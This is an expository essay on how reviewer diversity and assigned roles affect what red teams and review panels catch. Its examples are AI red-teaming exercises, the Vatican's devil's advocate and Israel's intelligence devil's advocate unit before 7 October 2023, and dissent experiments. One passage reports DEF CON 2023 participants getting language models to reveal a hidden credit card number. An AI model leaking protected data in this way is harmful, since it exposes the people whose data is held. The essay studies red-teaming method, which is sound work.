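# Demographic diversity and assigned perspectives in red teams and review panels

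## Two ways to fill gaps in a review, and how to measure them

Organisations often ask a group of people to look for faults in a decision or system before anyone relies on it. Jurors test a prosecutor's case, software engineers read each other's code, and AI companies pay people to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. This last practice is a form of red teaming, a term from the military and computer security for deliberately trying to make a system or plan fail to find its weaknesses before others do.

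Red teams and review panels miss problems that none of their members thinks to look for. People with similar training and similar lives tend to find the same failure modes (distinct ways in which a system, plan or judgement can go wrong) and overlook the same ones. The two common remedies are to change who the reviewers are and to change their instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both a red team's composition and its instructions among the things that can significantly influence which risks the team covers. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low.

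### Who the reviewers are and what they are asked to do

Demographic composition is the mix of race, gender, age, region or similar characteristics among reviewers. The argument for varying it is that people learn different things from living different lives. Someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years will probably spot a badly placed ramp on a building plan sooner than someone who has not.

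An assigned perspective is an instruction to look for certain flaws or speak for certain interests, given to a reviewer whoever that reviewer is. It comes in three kinds:

- A devil's advocate argues against the favoured view, whatever that person believes.
- A specialist, such as a doctor or a fact-checker, examines the parts of the material that call for knowledge of a field.
- A reader told what to look for may have no contrary opinion and no special knowledge. An editor might ask one proofreader to check only the dates and another only the sums.

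Specialists fit the definition a little awkwardly, since the organisation picks the person as well as the task. They belong here because the organisation picks them for their knowledge, not for a trait that may or may not come with it.

The two remedies can be combined. Demographic matching means giving a task about a group to reviewers who belong to that group. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this in *STAR* by assigning people to attack a chatbot on the subject of their own race or gender.

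A genuine dissenter is a group member who actually holds the minority view. A devil's advocate may privately agree with the majority. So may a new member from an under-represented group, because people disagree within groups and often agree across them. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) makes this point about people who rate offensive text. Drawing on earlier work by Sap and colleagues, it treats raters' attitudes and beliefs as the immediate basis of their ratings. Demographic identity correlates with those beliefs to some degree but does not determine the ratings. A panel's demographic mix is therefore not a reliable measure of how much dissent it contains.

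### Where a finding can get lost

A city council might test a chatbot that gives advice on welfare benefits. In the first stage, noticing, a reviewer who has lived on disability benefit sees that the chatbot gives wrong advice about reporting a part-time job. The reviewer then has to voice the point, which may be hard in a meeting full of engineers. Next, the panel has to judge the error serious, but it might class it as a minor wording problem. The last stage is uptake, meaning whether a reported finding changes the decision. If the council launches the chatbot unchanged, residents get the same wrong advice they would have got without a review.

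The remedies act on different stages. Appointing a devil's advocate gives someone permission to object, which helps with voicing, but does not give them new knowledge of benefit rules. A recruit with the right experience may notice more and still keep quiet. Reviewers from the affected group may also judge a known flaw more severely than others do, which is different from discovering it. Studies do not always separate these stages. Samuel Sommers's mock-jury experiments, for instance, recorded what jurors said aloud, but not what they noticed and kept to themselves.

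AI red teaming combines some of the stages. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, drawing on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. Organisers assemble a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the evidence to reduce the misbehaviour and test later models. The final step covers both judging and uptake, and the people who elicited the behaviour may have no part in it. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour. A reviewer can notice a flaw and report it clearly, only for it to be discarded at this step because the organiser's definition excludes it.

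Uptake also requires money and staff time. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, recommend that organisations put the staff and resources for fixing problems in place before an exercise begins. However, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies. An uptake rate alone does not show whether an organisation deliberately accepted a small risk or never read the report.

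### Why a raw count of finds misleads

Coverage is the share of possible failure modes that a review reaches. Overlap is the extent to which different reviewers find the same flaws. A false alarm is a reported flaw that turns out not to be one. Readers can learn very little about any of these three from a raw count of reports.

A large public exercise in August 2023 shows why. At DEF CON, a computer security conference, more than 2,200 people tried to make eight language models misbehave in 21 ways that the organisers had specified. According to Friedler and colleagues, the task of extracting a hidden credit card number drew more than 2,000 submissions, and in more than a thousand of them a model revealed the number. Judges accepted only about half of all submissions as showing a vulnerability. Because the organisers had fixed the list beforehand, no number of submissions could have revealed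 a kind of failure that was not on it.

The thousand card-number submissions may document one failure mode or several, depending on what counts as new. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers several workable definitions. If testers use a fixed list of categories, every leaked card number is the same failure. If they call a failure new when existing fixes would not have stopped it, each trick that gets round the latest patch counts again. A looser rule counts a failure as new if it resembles no earlier one. Two panels that use different rules will report different totals for the same work.

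Li and colleagues also propose measuring what testing has missed by the probability that the next session with the system will produce a failure unlike any seen so far. Their method keeps a running upper limit on this probability, and a developer can stop testing once the limit falls below a chosen threshold. A count of the failures found can't show when to stop. But the probability weights failures by how often they would occur in use. If one session in a thousand is in a minority language and the system fails in all of those sessions in the same way, that failure mode adds only 0.001 to the probability. Readers who care about small groups also need the unweighted share of failure modes.

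Flaws also differ in importance. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) point out in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that a method that is very good at finding small faults may be poor at finding large ones, and so may do little to improve reliability.

Success rates are not a safe substitute for counts. AI red teaming usually reports the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that a judge marks as having produced the unwanted behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing these rates. The underlying quantities must be comparable, including the attackers' goals and the number of tries each had, and the judge's verdicts must validly measure the behaviour. If one panel tries easy targets and another tries hard ones, the first can have the higher rate even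 if its members are less skilled. Even a valid rate doesn't account for overlap, since a reviewer who repeats one successful attack a hundred times scores 100%.

### The chance that a panel finds a flaw

Suppose that reviewer 1 finds a particular flaw with probability p₁, reviewer 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to reviewer n. The panel misses the flaw only if every member misses it, so

P(panel finds the flaw) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

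Adding this probability over all the flaws gives the expected number of distinct finds.

The formula assumes that reviewers miss any given flaw independently, so that one reviewer's miss doesn't make another's more or less likely. That is reasonable when people work separately. The assumption fails when they confer, or when one confident member persuades the rest that nothing is wrong, and the formula then usually overstates how much the group will catch.

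There is a subtler trap, which Littlewood and colleagues analysed for software. Even if reviewers work independently on every flaw, it is a mistake to multiply their average miss rates, because some flaws are harder than others. When one reviewer misses a flaw, that is a sign that the flaw is hard, and a similar reviewer will probably miss it too. If A(i) and B(i) are the chances that methods A and B miss flaw i, then

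average of A(i)·B(i) = (average of A) × (average of B) + covariance of A and B.

When the same method is applied twice, the covariance equals the variance, which cannot be negative. Repeating a method therefore does worse than expected from the averages, unless every flaw is equally hard to find. Two different methods can do better than expected if the flaws that are hard for one are easy for the other.

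Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on computer science students. Half the students learned to check code by reading it and half to test a program by running it. They then examined two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. After exclusions there were 27 checkers and 36 testers. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. From these individual rates the researchers calculated that two checkers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. In the first program the mixed pair had a smaller lead, missing 19.9% against 23.5% for two checkers. The pair results were calculated rather than observed, and eight faults is a small set. Still, all the participants were computer science students, and the two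 groups caught different faults after different training and with different tasks, so assigning different work can reduce overlap in what reviewers miss without changing the kind of person doing it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A system has ten flaws of type X and ten of type Y. Four reviewers with similar backgrounds each find any given X flaw with probability 0.5 and any given Y flaw with probability 0.05. The panel finds a given X flaw with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, and a given Y flaw with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. On average, it finds about 11.2 distinct flaws, of which about 9.4 are type X.

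The organisation can now replace one member with someone who has the reverse strengths, 0.05 on X and 0.5 on Y. If it cannot observe those strengths, it has to recruit on a demographic trait instead. Suppose that 30% of people with the trait have the reverse strengths and the rest have the same strengths as the original four. Or the organisation can keep the panel and tell one member to concentrate on Y, which moves that member to 0.35 on X and 0.2 on Y.

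| Panel | Expected X finds | Expected Y finds | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four alike | 9.4 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| One replaced by a reviewer with the reverse strengths | 8.8 | 5.7 | 14.5 |
| One replaced by a recruit whose trait predicts those strengths 30% of the time | 9.2 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| One original member told to look for Y | 9.2 | 3.1 | 12.3 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

Recruiting the right person is by far the best single change. Recruiting on the trait and giving the instruction produce almost equal results. The instruction moves a reviewer exactly a third of the way from the original strengths to the reverse ones, so recruiting on the trait does better only if the trait predicts the reverse strengths more than a third of the time. An instruction can also do harm. If the member told to look for Y drops to 0.35 on X but doesn't know what a Y flaw looks like and stays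 at 0.05, the expected total falls to 11.0, below that of the unchanged panel. But an instruction is easy to repeat, and giving the original, working version to all four members brings the total to about 14.1.

Every reviewer in the table, old or new, instructed or not, finds 5.5 flaws on average when working alone. Each panel will therefore hand in about 22 reports, and a manager who counts reports will see no difference between the worst panel and the best. The better panels find more distinct flaws only because their reviewers' reports overlap less.

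In a real review nobody knows the total number of flaws, but one way to estimate it is from the overlap between reviewers' findings. Software engineers since Eick and colleagues have done this with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts. In its simplest form, if two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Two of the alike reviewers above would find 5.5 flaws each, with about 2.5 in common, giving an estimate of about 12. The estimate leaves out about eight of the twenty flaws, mostly of type Y, which both reviewers nearly always miss. Agreement between similar people can therefore make a list look close to complete when it is missing nearly all the flaws of one type.

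Which remedy works better depends on how well a trait predicts the relevant knowledge and how far an instruction can substitute for that knowledge. Both probably vary from one setting to another. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a systematic review of research on data annotation, describes age, gender and race as poor proxies for expertise. It also cites work by Wallace and colleagues in which people with direct lived experience of a subject labelled material more accurately than paid crowdworkers. These points favour recruiting people for the experience itself where an organisation can find out who has it.

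On the second quantity, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had a language model attack other models under 45 versions of real instructions. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 from changing the model under attack. Narrower instructions did not reliably raise the success rate. For harms to people's autonomy, it fell from 19.2% under the broadest wording to 15.3% under the narrowest, while for psychological harm it dipped and then rose to its highest level, 22.7%. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that no one was asked to look for. However, because the attackers were models and the experiment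 measured success rates, it provides little evidence about how many different flaws a person would find under the same instructions.

### Finding more flaws and having a say

People also defend representative panels as fair or legitimate, which is a different claim from saying that such panels find more. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) makes this distinction for the people whose ratings developers use to train language models. Their ratings may count as evidence of some fact, such as whether an answer is harmful, or may carry authority because the raters belong to a group that represents the public.

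The two roles can require different panels. Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which roughly matches the population. If the aim is to catch many kinds of harm, diversity matters more, and a group that makes up 2% of the population might deserve one seat in four. If the aim is authority, Coyne argues for random and representative selection, which would often leave the same group without a seat on a panel of four. Evidence that a representative panel found no additional flaws would weaken the argument that it catches more harms, but not the argument that it has more authority.

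## Standing offices of dissent: the Vatican and Israeli military intelligence

Most assigned perspectives last for a single meeting or test. The Catholic Church and Israeli military intelligence each made objecting a permanent job, with a title, set duties and a right to speak. Such an office ensures that someone voices objections, but it is less clear that its holder notices more problems than other people do, or that anyone in charge listens.

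### How the Promoter of the Faith worked

The Promoter of the Faith, popularly known as the devil's advocate, is the Vatican official who examines proposals to declare a dead person a saint. Pope Sixtus V created the department that handled these cases, the Congregation of Rites, in 1588, but Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, found no mention of a promoter in its founding document. The office grew gradually out of the work of a church prosecutor, the *promotor fiscalis*, whom officials were already describing in 1595 as the adversary in these cases. In 1630 the Congregation ordered the promoter to put objections in writing, and in January 1631 Pope Urban VIII appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent Promoter of the Faith. The current promoter, Alberto Royo Mejía, instead traces the post to Sixtus in Catholic World Report's *Meet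 the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024).

The reasoning came from medieval criminal law. A judge looked biased if he both brought a charge and ruled on it, so from the thirteenth century church courts gave the accuser's role to someone else. Canonisation cases eventually divided the roles in a similar way. A postulator presented the case for the candidate, the promoter argued against it, and the pope decided. Gray argues that this helps the judge stay impartial, because someone who has to develop both sides of a case easily forms an early opinion and then discounts whatever conflicts with it.

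A person normally becomes a saint by being beatified, which confers the title "blessed", and then canonised. By the late seventeenth century the promoter or a deputy took part from the local inquiry onwards. The promoter wrote the questions that witnesses answered under oath, and could also read the candidate's writings and visit the grave. From 1678 the local judges also had to hear witnesses whom the postulator had not chosen, generally at the promoter's request. Once the file reached Rome, a deputy separately studied whether the inquiry was valid, whether the evidence proved virtue or martyrdom, and whether it proved the miracles. The promoter then submitted written objections, the candidate's advocate replied, and the cardinals and the pope considered both.

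These objections could concern the law or the facts. A decree of 1642 obliged the promoter to write down the difficulties in every case, but Gray adds that the job did not require inventing objections or pressing trivial ones. In 1610, the prosecutor declared that he had nothing to say against the candidate, Charles Borromeo, a former archbishop of Milan. The holder of the office was therefore not strictly a devil's advocate.

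The promoter could not reject a candidate but could slow a case down. Officials had to summon the promoter to each formal step, and the advocate had to answer the written objections. Cases also backed up, according to Royo, because one official had to study them all. It is hard to say how many years this added. Barro and McCleary (2017), in *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, put the average gap between death and canonisation since 1590 at almost 200 years, but that includes all the time before anyone proposed the candidate, and the church's 1917 code of law separately imposed a 50-year wait.

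### What changed in 1983

The contest between promoter and advocate had been losing importance for decades. In 1930 Pius XI gave the Congregation a section of historians to study old cases that had no living witnesses, and these historians, rather than the candidate's advocate, answered the promoter's objections about documents. *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) reduced its role much further. Local bishops now run the inquiry, and in Rome officials called relators prepare the case file with outside collaborators. The promoter chairs and votes in the meeting of theologians that assesses the file, writes the report on that meeting, and then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as a non-voting expert.

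John Paul II kept the post of devil's advocate under the name "Promotor of the Faith or Prelate Theologian", although Barro and McCleary write that he eliminated it. Sources disagree about how much of the old job survives. Royo says the function is still to prepare in writing every possible argument against the candidate. Gray points out that the law no longer explicitly requires the promoter to oppose anyone, and the 1983 list of duties includes no such requirement. Under these rules, a promoter can still raise objections, but now also chairs the discussion of them and votes on the outcome.

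### Whether the weaker office produced more saints

A common inference is that the Church took off its brake in 1983 and the number of saints shot up as a result. Barro and McCleary counted beatifications and canonisations by every pope since 1590. They left out martyrs, whom popes often declare in large groups. Their totals give these rates:

| Popes | Beatified | Per year | Canonised | Per year |
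|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban VII to Benedict XV, 1590–1922 | 152 | 0.5 | 84 | 0.3 |
| Pius XI to John Paul I, 1922–1978 | 107 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.4 |
| John Paul II, 1978–2005 | 319 | 12.0 | 80 | 3.0 |
| Benedict XVI, 2005–2013 | 92 | 11.7 | 42 | 5.3 |
| Francis, 2013–2016 only | 35 | 9.2 | 33 | 8.7 |

The dates don't fit the inference well. Canonisations became more than five times as frequent after 1922, while the promoter still had full powers under the 1917 code. John Paul II then roughly doubled the rate. Beatifications fit better, since they rose about sixfold under him, but the totals for his reign don't separate the years before the reform from those after it.

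Several other rules changed at about the same time. According to Barro and McCleary, beatification now requires one miracle instead of two or more, and canonisation requires one further miracle instead of two. The waiting period after death fell from 50 years to five. Royo also credits the relators with speeding cases up considerably. This explanation overlaps with the common inference, because the relators took over work from the promoter. But handling cases faster can raise the number of saints without lowering the standard for each candidate.

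Each pope's own policy is another possible factor. Barro and McCleary built a statistical model that accounts for variables including the number of Catholics in each region, the length of a pope's reign and his age on taking office. By their estimate, John Paul II beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes would have in the same circumstances, and canonised four times as many. Benedict XVI, working under the same 1983 rules, beatified four times as many as earlier popes would have, but his canonisations were within the normal range. If the rules alone explained the increase, the two popes' results should be more alike. This argument depends on the model, though, because their raw rates of beatification are nearly equal.

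The backlog explains much of what followed. There were 105 beatified people waiting for canonisation when John Paul II took office, and 399 when Francis did. Popes can also speed up a favoured case, most often by waiving the requirement for a miracle, according to *Pope Francis canonized 942 saints during his papacy*. The total in that title includes the 813 martyrs of Otranto, victims of an Ottoman siege in 1480, whom Francis canonised as a single group.

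Barro and McCleary think that popes wanted more saints to compete with Protestant churches, especially in Latin America, and that this competition raised beatifications by up to 50% in some cases. They think the requirements were lowered deliberately for this purpose. If they are right, the same policy partly explains both the weaker office and the larger number of saints. The loss of a formal opponent may well have added to the rise, but the totals can't show by how much, and they are a poor measure of the promoter's usefulness. A better measure would be how many serious defects promoters found that other officials had missed, and what happened to those cases.

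### A unit created to contradict

Israel set up its office after Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. The military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, had rated an offensive as unlikely up to the day itself. Its analysts had assumed that Egypt would not go to war without mobile air defences. The Cipher Brief traces the military's "Devil's Advocate" unit to a recommendation by the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the failure. The unit's Hebrew name is *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is true". Shmuel Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, describes its mandate in *7 October* (2024) as challenging the assessments and conventional wisdom of Aman's mainstream.

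INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, published by the Israeli security think tank in January 2024, reviews a history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza. The historians compare four approaches, including devil's advocacy, peer review and "alternative thinking", and prefer to call the unit a red team. An adversarial style becomes unwelcome over time, they write, as analysts take the criticism personally and relations worsen. The critics may also lose touch with current discussions or misjudge a case because they don't know all the details. The historians recommend combining confrontation with dialogue, and think the unit works best when the head of Aman trusts the person running it.

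All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, relaying Army Radio, reports that the unit had two officers on 7 October 2023 and could examine only the assessments of Aman's Research Division, not the work of the whole directorate. Bar likewise writes that the military had cut the number of officers and lowered the commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance. He gives no earlier figures, so the size of the cut is unclear. The history that INSS reviewed describes the unit's ups and downs over five decades, ending with a decision by Tamir Hayman, a former head of Aman, to make it a civilian body.

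Yet its head could still reach the people who mattered, and in September 2023 he used that access.

### Four warnings in a week

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and, with allied groups, killed around 1,200 people in Israel. In the preceding weeks, the head of the devil's advocate unit had four times challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the broadcaster Channel 12. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, which he says went to all military and political decision-makers. He also spoke at an annual strategic assessment session on the 26th and made his case to the head of military intelligence at a weekly discussion the next day.

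He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. He cited progress in talks on normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, and signs that the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. He was right that Hamas was not deterred and that a clash was near. But the quoted passages contain no date, method or scale. "Confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, and nothing in the passages describes thousands of people crossing the fence or attacks on towns and bases.

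The warning could still have been useful. Bar puts the force on the Gaza border at about two reduced infantry brigades and one armoured battalion, so a general expectation of trouble could have justified sending more troops. But the account rests on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after events had proved him right. The two notes are stronger evidence than his recollection, since he dated them and says many people received them.

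Judging the unit's warnings also requires knowing how often it had predicted attacks that never came, which neither Bar nor The Times of Israel reports. Suppose that war breaks out in one month out of every hundred. A unit that warns every month will predict every war, but each warning has only a 1% chance of being right. For a second unit that warns before every war and in only ten of the other 99 months, the chance is one in eleven, or about 9%. A commander could sensibly raise the alert when the second unit warns and ignore the first.

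A unit ordered to contradict the mainstream view will often be wrong if that view is usually right. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza accept this and do not judge the unit's success by the accuracy of its forecasts. They value it for making analysts expose their own assumptions and compete over the interpretation of evidence. That is a reasonable purpose, but it does little to help a commander decide how to act on a particular warning. In the book, four former senior members each recount an episode, including the discovery of Syria's nuclear reactor and the surprise of the Arab Spring. These episodes were selected, so they cannot show how often the unit raised false alarms. Recipients may also discount whatever an appointed critic tells them, a risk that psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments.

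### What the border soldiers and a translator saw

Soldiers in observation units, who watched the Gaza border through cameras and other sensors, had noticed something more specific. Most were women, and many were young conscripts. According to Bar, they reported for months that Hamas was rehearsing an attack. Videos that Hamas posted on social media showed the same kind of exercise, in which men broke through copies of the fence and its watchtowers, drove forward in vans, and moved from building to building in a mock Israeli village, shooting at cardboard targets. Intercepted communications from some exercises named particular towns. The intercepts went to the regional division, but Bar writes that the reports did not reach Aman and played no part in its overall assessment.

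Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had obtained the plan itself, at the beginning of 2022 according to Bar. The plan went into a shared store of raw intelligence under the code name "Wall of Jericho". A 25-year-old female non-commissioned officer with expert knowledge of Hamas and Islam translated it and listed the signs that would show Hamas was about to carry it out. She repeatedly asked for a meeting to discuss the plan, but her superiors refused until 28 September, when they agreed to hold one after the holidays. Hamas attacked before the meeting took place.

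A report by IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an e-mail from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 it calls Sergeant "V", who is probably the same person. She sent it to the intelligence director of the Gaza Division and other senior officers in late September or early October. She wrote, "It is no longer a plan only on paper," and compared her message to blowing a ram's horn to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel had replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

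These women noticed the danger mainly because of where they worked and what they knew. The observers watched the same stretch of border every day, and the translator could read the plan and understand its religious references. There is no evidence that being young or female helped any of them notice it. The case therefore supports listening to people with different jobs and knowledge, which is not quite the same as varying a panel's demographic composition. If gender mattered, it probably affected how seriously others took the women afterwards.

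### Why nobody acted

Bar reports that some people later blamed the refusals on the translator's junior rank and the fact that she was a woman, but he doesn't name these people or endorse the claim. He says more about rank, writing that some political leaders were reluctant to heed younger officers with a fraction of their experience. He also recalls a prime minister asking a senior analyst, "When was the last time you had to run a country?"

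Most of the accounts attribute the failure to the prevailing assumption. The Cipher Brief describes the belief that Hamas would not launch a complex attack as an article of faith among policymakers and senior defence officials, which analysts' reports to the contrary could not change. Bar thinks politics reinforced it. The government's policy was to keep Gaza quiet with Qatari money and the threat of reprisals, and he thinks intelligence officers unknowingly censored themselves to stay useful and avoid angering ministers.

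He also describes a more mundane obstacle. Intelligence collectors had once sent relevant material directly to analysts. To cope with the volume of data, the agencies moved to a common store from which analysts took what they thought they needed. An analyst who was sure that Hamas was deterred had little reason to look for an invasion plan. Even the commander of Unit 8200 did not know about the plan, according to Bar, although he had warned his staff in writing two weeks before the attack that the failure of 1973 could happen again.

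The Israeli military published its internal review in February 2025, as Roll (2025) notes in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*. Field reports had often failed to reach Aman's leaders, according to an All Israel News report on the lessons the directorate drew. In November 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, dismissed several senior officers for failing to prevent the attack, Connor (2025) reports in *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*. The dismissals do not show whether rank, gender or the shared assumption did most to stop the warnings.

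Low rank and gender cannot be the whole explanation for why the translator's warnings failed. The head of the Devil's Advocate Unit was a man with a formal right to be heard, and his warnings changed no more than hers did. Bar reports that Aman's own leaders asked to brief the security cabinet on a growing danger of war on several fronts, and that the political level blocked them. Rank and gender may still have counted against the translator, since she had a detailed plan to show and should have been harder to dismiss than a colleague with a general argument. Lawfare points out that the signs look far clearer in hindsight, but that is a weaker excuse in her case, because her superiors could have held a meeting without agreeing with her.

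The appointed critic had an argument about why Hamas might want a fight, while the people closer to the evidence had signs of how it was preparing for one. Together, these would have made a stronger case than either did alone, but the unit's narrow remit made combining them unlikely. A critic who may examine only the Research Division's assessments can dispute how analysts interpreted their material, but will probably never see a report that failed to reach those analysts.

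Aman is now changing both arrangements. According to All Israel News, it is enlarging the unit, extending its authority to every part of the directorate and raising the rank of its head to brigadier general. It also plans to share intelligence more closely with officers in field units. Higher rank should make the appointed critic harder to ignore, but a sergeant with a translated plan still depends on her superiors to pass it on. Ynet reports that dozens of intelligence reservists, including lieutenant colonels, have complained to Israel's state comptroller that the directorate still silences dissent (*Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*).

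## Experiments comparing assigned devil's advocates with genuine dissenters

In a laboratory, psychologists can test how people respond to nearly the same warning from an appointed critic and from someone who volunteers it, a comparison that isn't possible with military commanders making real decisions. Researchers first compared decisions made with and without a devil's advocate, and found that having one usually helped.

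### Devil's advocates in business planning

Research on organised disagreement in companies goes back to Richard Mason's 1969 study of dialectical inquiry, in which a critic answers a plan with a rival plan. A devil's advocate only criticises the plan. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of the two methods over the following fifty years. Case studies inside organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments, mostly on students, favoured the devil's advocate.

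*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes a typical experiment. Participants read a case about a company and wrote alternative strategies and recommendations for it. Some worked with an expert's proposal, the traditional approach the researchers hoped to improve on. Others received the devil's advocate or dialectical version on paper or videotape, so they had more analysis to consider but could not argue with the advocate in person.

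Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied live groups of fast-rising middle managers. Groups that used either conflict method, dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy, made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. The difference was statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation but doesn't show how large the improvement was. Members of the conflict groups also reported rethinking their own assumptions more. However, they accepted their group's decision less readily, which matters if the same people have to carry it out.

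Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups' recommendations with those of their individual members. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than their best member had. Consensus groups' recommendations were not significantly better than their average member's.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that individuals made better judgements after exposure to a devil's advocate than without it. This is good evidence for giving decision-makers a critique, but weaker evidence for appointing a critic in a meeting, where people also have to get along.

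In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly the number of considerations a person can weigh together, and gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to write their plans. Devil's advocate groups made up of low-complexity members produced worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally in the decision.

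In all these comparisons, the alternative to an appointed critic was an expert, a consensus or another formal procedure. None included a person who really opposed the plan.

### The same words from a believer and a role-player

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had doubted the technique for years before testing it with three graduate students in 1998. The experiment was published in 2001, and she describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

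Participants sat around a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They read about a personal injury case and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ranged from $1 to $75,000 at the bottom to over $525,000 at the top. Nemeth knew from a pretest that people favoured a low sum in this case, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

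The messages that participants then received from the rest of their group were preprogrammed. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in one version of the experiment. In the other two versions, the third member argued for high compensation, using the same arguments in both. Participants believed in one of these versions that this was the person's true opinion, and in the other that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

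Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated original ones from paraphrases, and noted whether participants were defending their own position or considering both sides. People who had faced a genuine dissenter listed the most original thoughts and gave balanced attention to both sides. People who had faced a role-player listed more thoughts supporting their first view. Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along.

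This does not quite establish that having a devil's advocate is worse than having no dissenter. People who heard the devil's advocate bolstered their own view more than people who heard the genuine dissenter, but Nemeth does not say whether they did so more than people who heard no dissent. Her account also doesn't give sample sizes or averages, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was.

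One objection is that participants assumed the role-player privately agreed with them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a genuine dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants did not know the first advocate's own opinion. They knew that the second agreed with the majority, and that the third believed the position she had to argue. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice typed the same prewritten comments in every version. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality.

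The genuine dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the devil's advocates did. The three advocates had similar effects. Even a dissenter who believed what she was arguing lost her advantage when the group knew that the experimenter had asked her to object.

### Why an appointed critic persuades less

Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they know the dissent is an act. They cannot tell how the speaker's words relate to their beliefs, and there is no point in trying to change a role-player's mind. Someone who persistently opposes a group without being asked to shows courage and conviction, which forces listeners to consider that they may be wrong.

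Participants knew what the sincere advocate believed, so doubt about her opinion can't be the whole explanation. Appointing someone to object may also make the objection less informative. A colleague who objects without being asked has probably seen a problem, whereas objections ordered by the chair would have come however good the plan was. The same is true of warnings from the Israeli unit. Nemeth's experiments don't show whether this loss of information matters more than the lack of visible courage.

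Advocates in real meetings have other handicaps, which the scripts removed. They have little to gain by pressing an unpopular argument and often fail to challenge the consensus vigorously, according to Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) adds that people who argue against their own beliefs can produce superficial counterarguments. But a live advocate can follow the discussion and attack its weakest point, which someone reading a prewritten script cannot do.

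Interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests a substitute for real dissent when everyone in a group agrees. She describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that chooses a stock and then requires a memo on why the choice is wrong. The memo takes several days to write and the writer has to answer questions about it, so the writer must investigate the decision as well as argue against it. Nemeth considers this about as close to a real dissenter as a firm can get, although she cites no figures on its results.

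A genuine dissenter may also have no effect. When the Catholic Church was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he made officials examine the evidence more carefully, but she offers no evidence of this.

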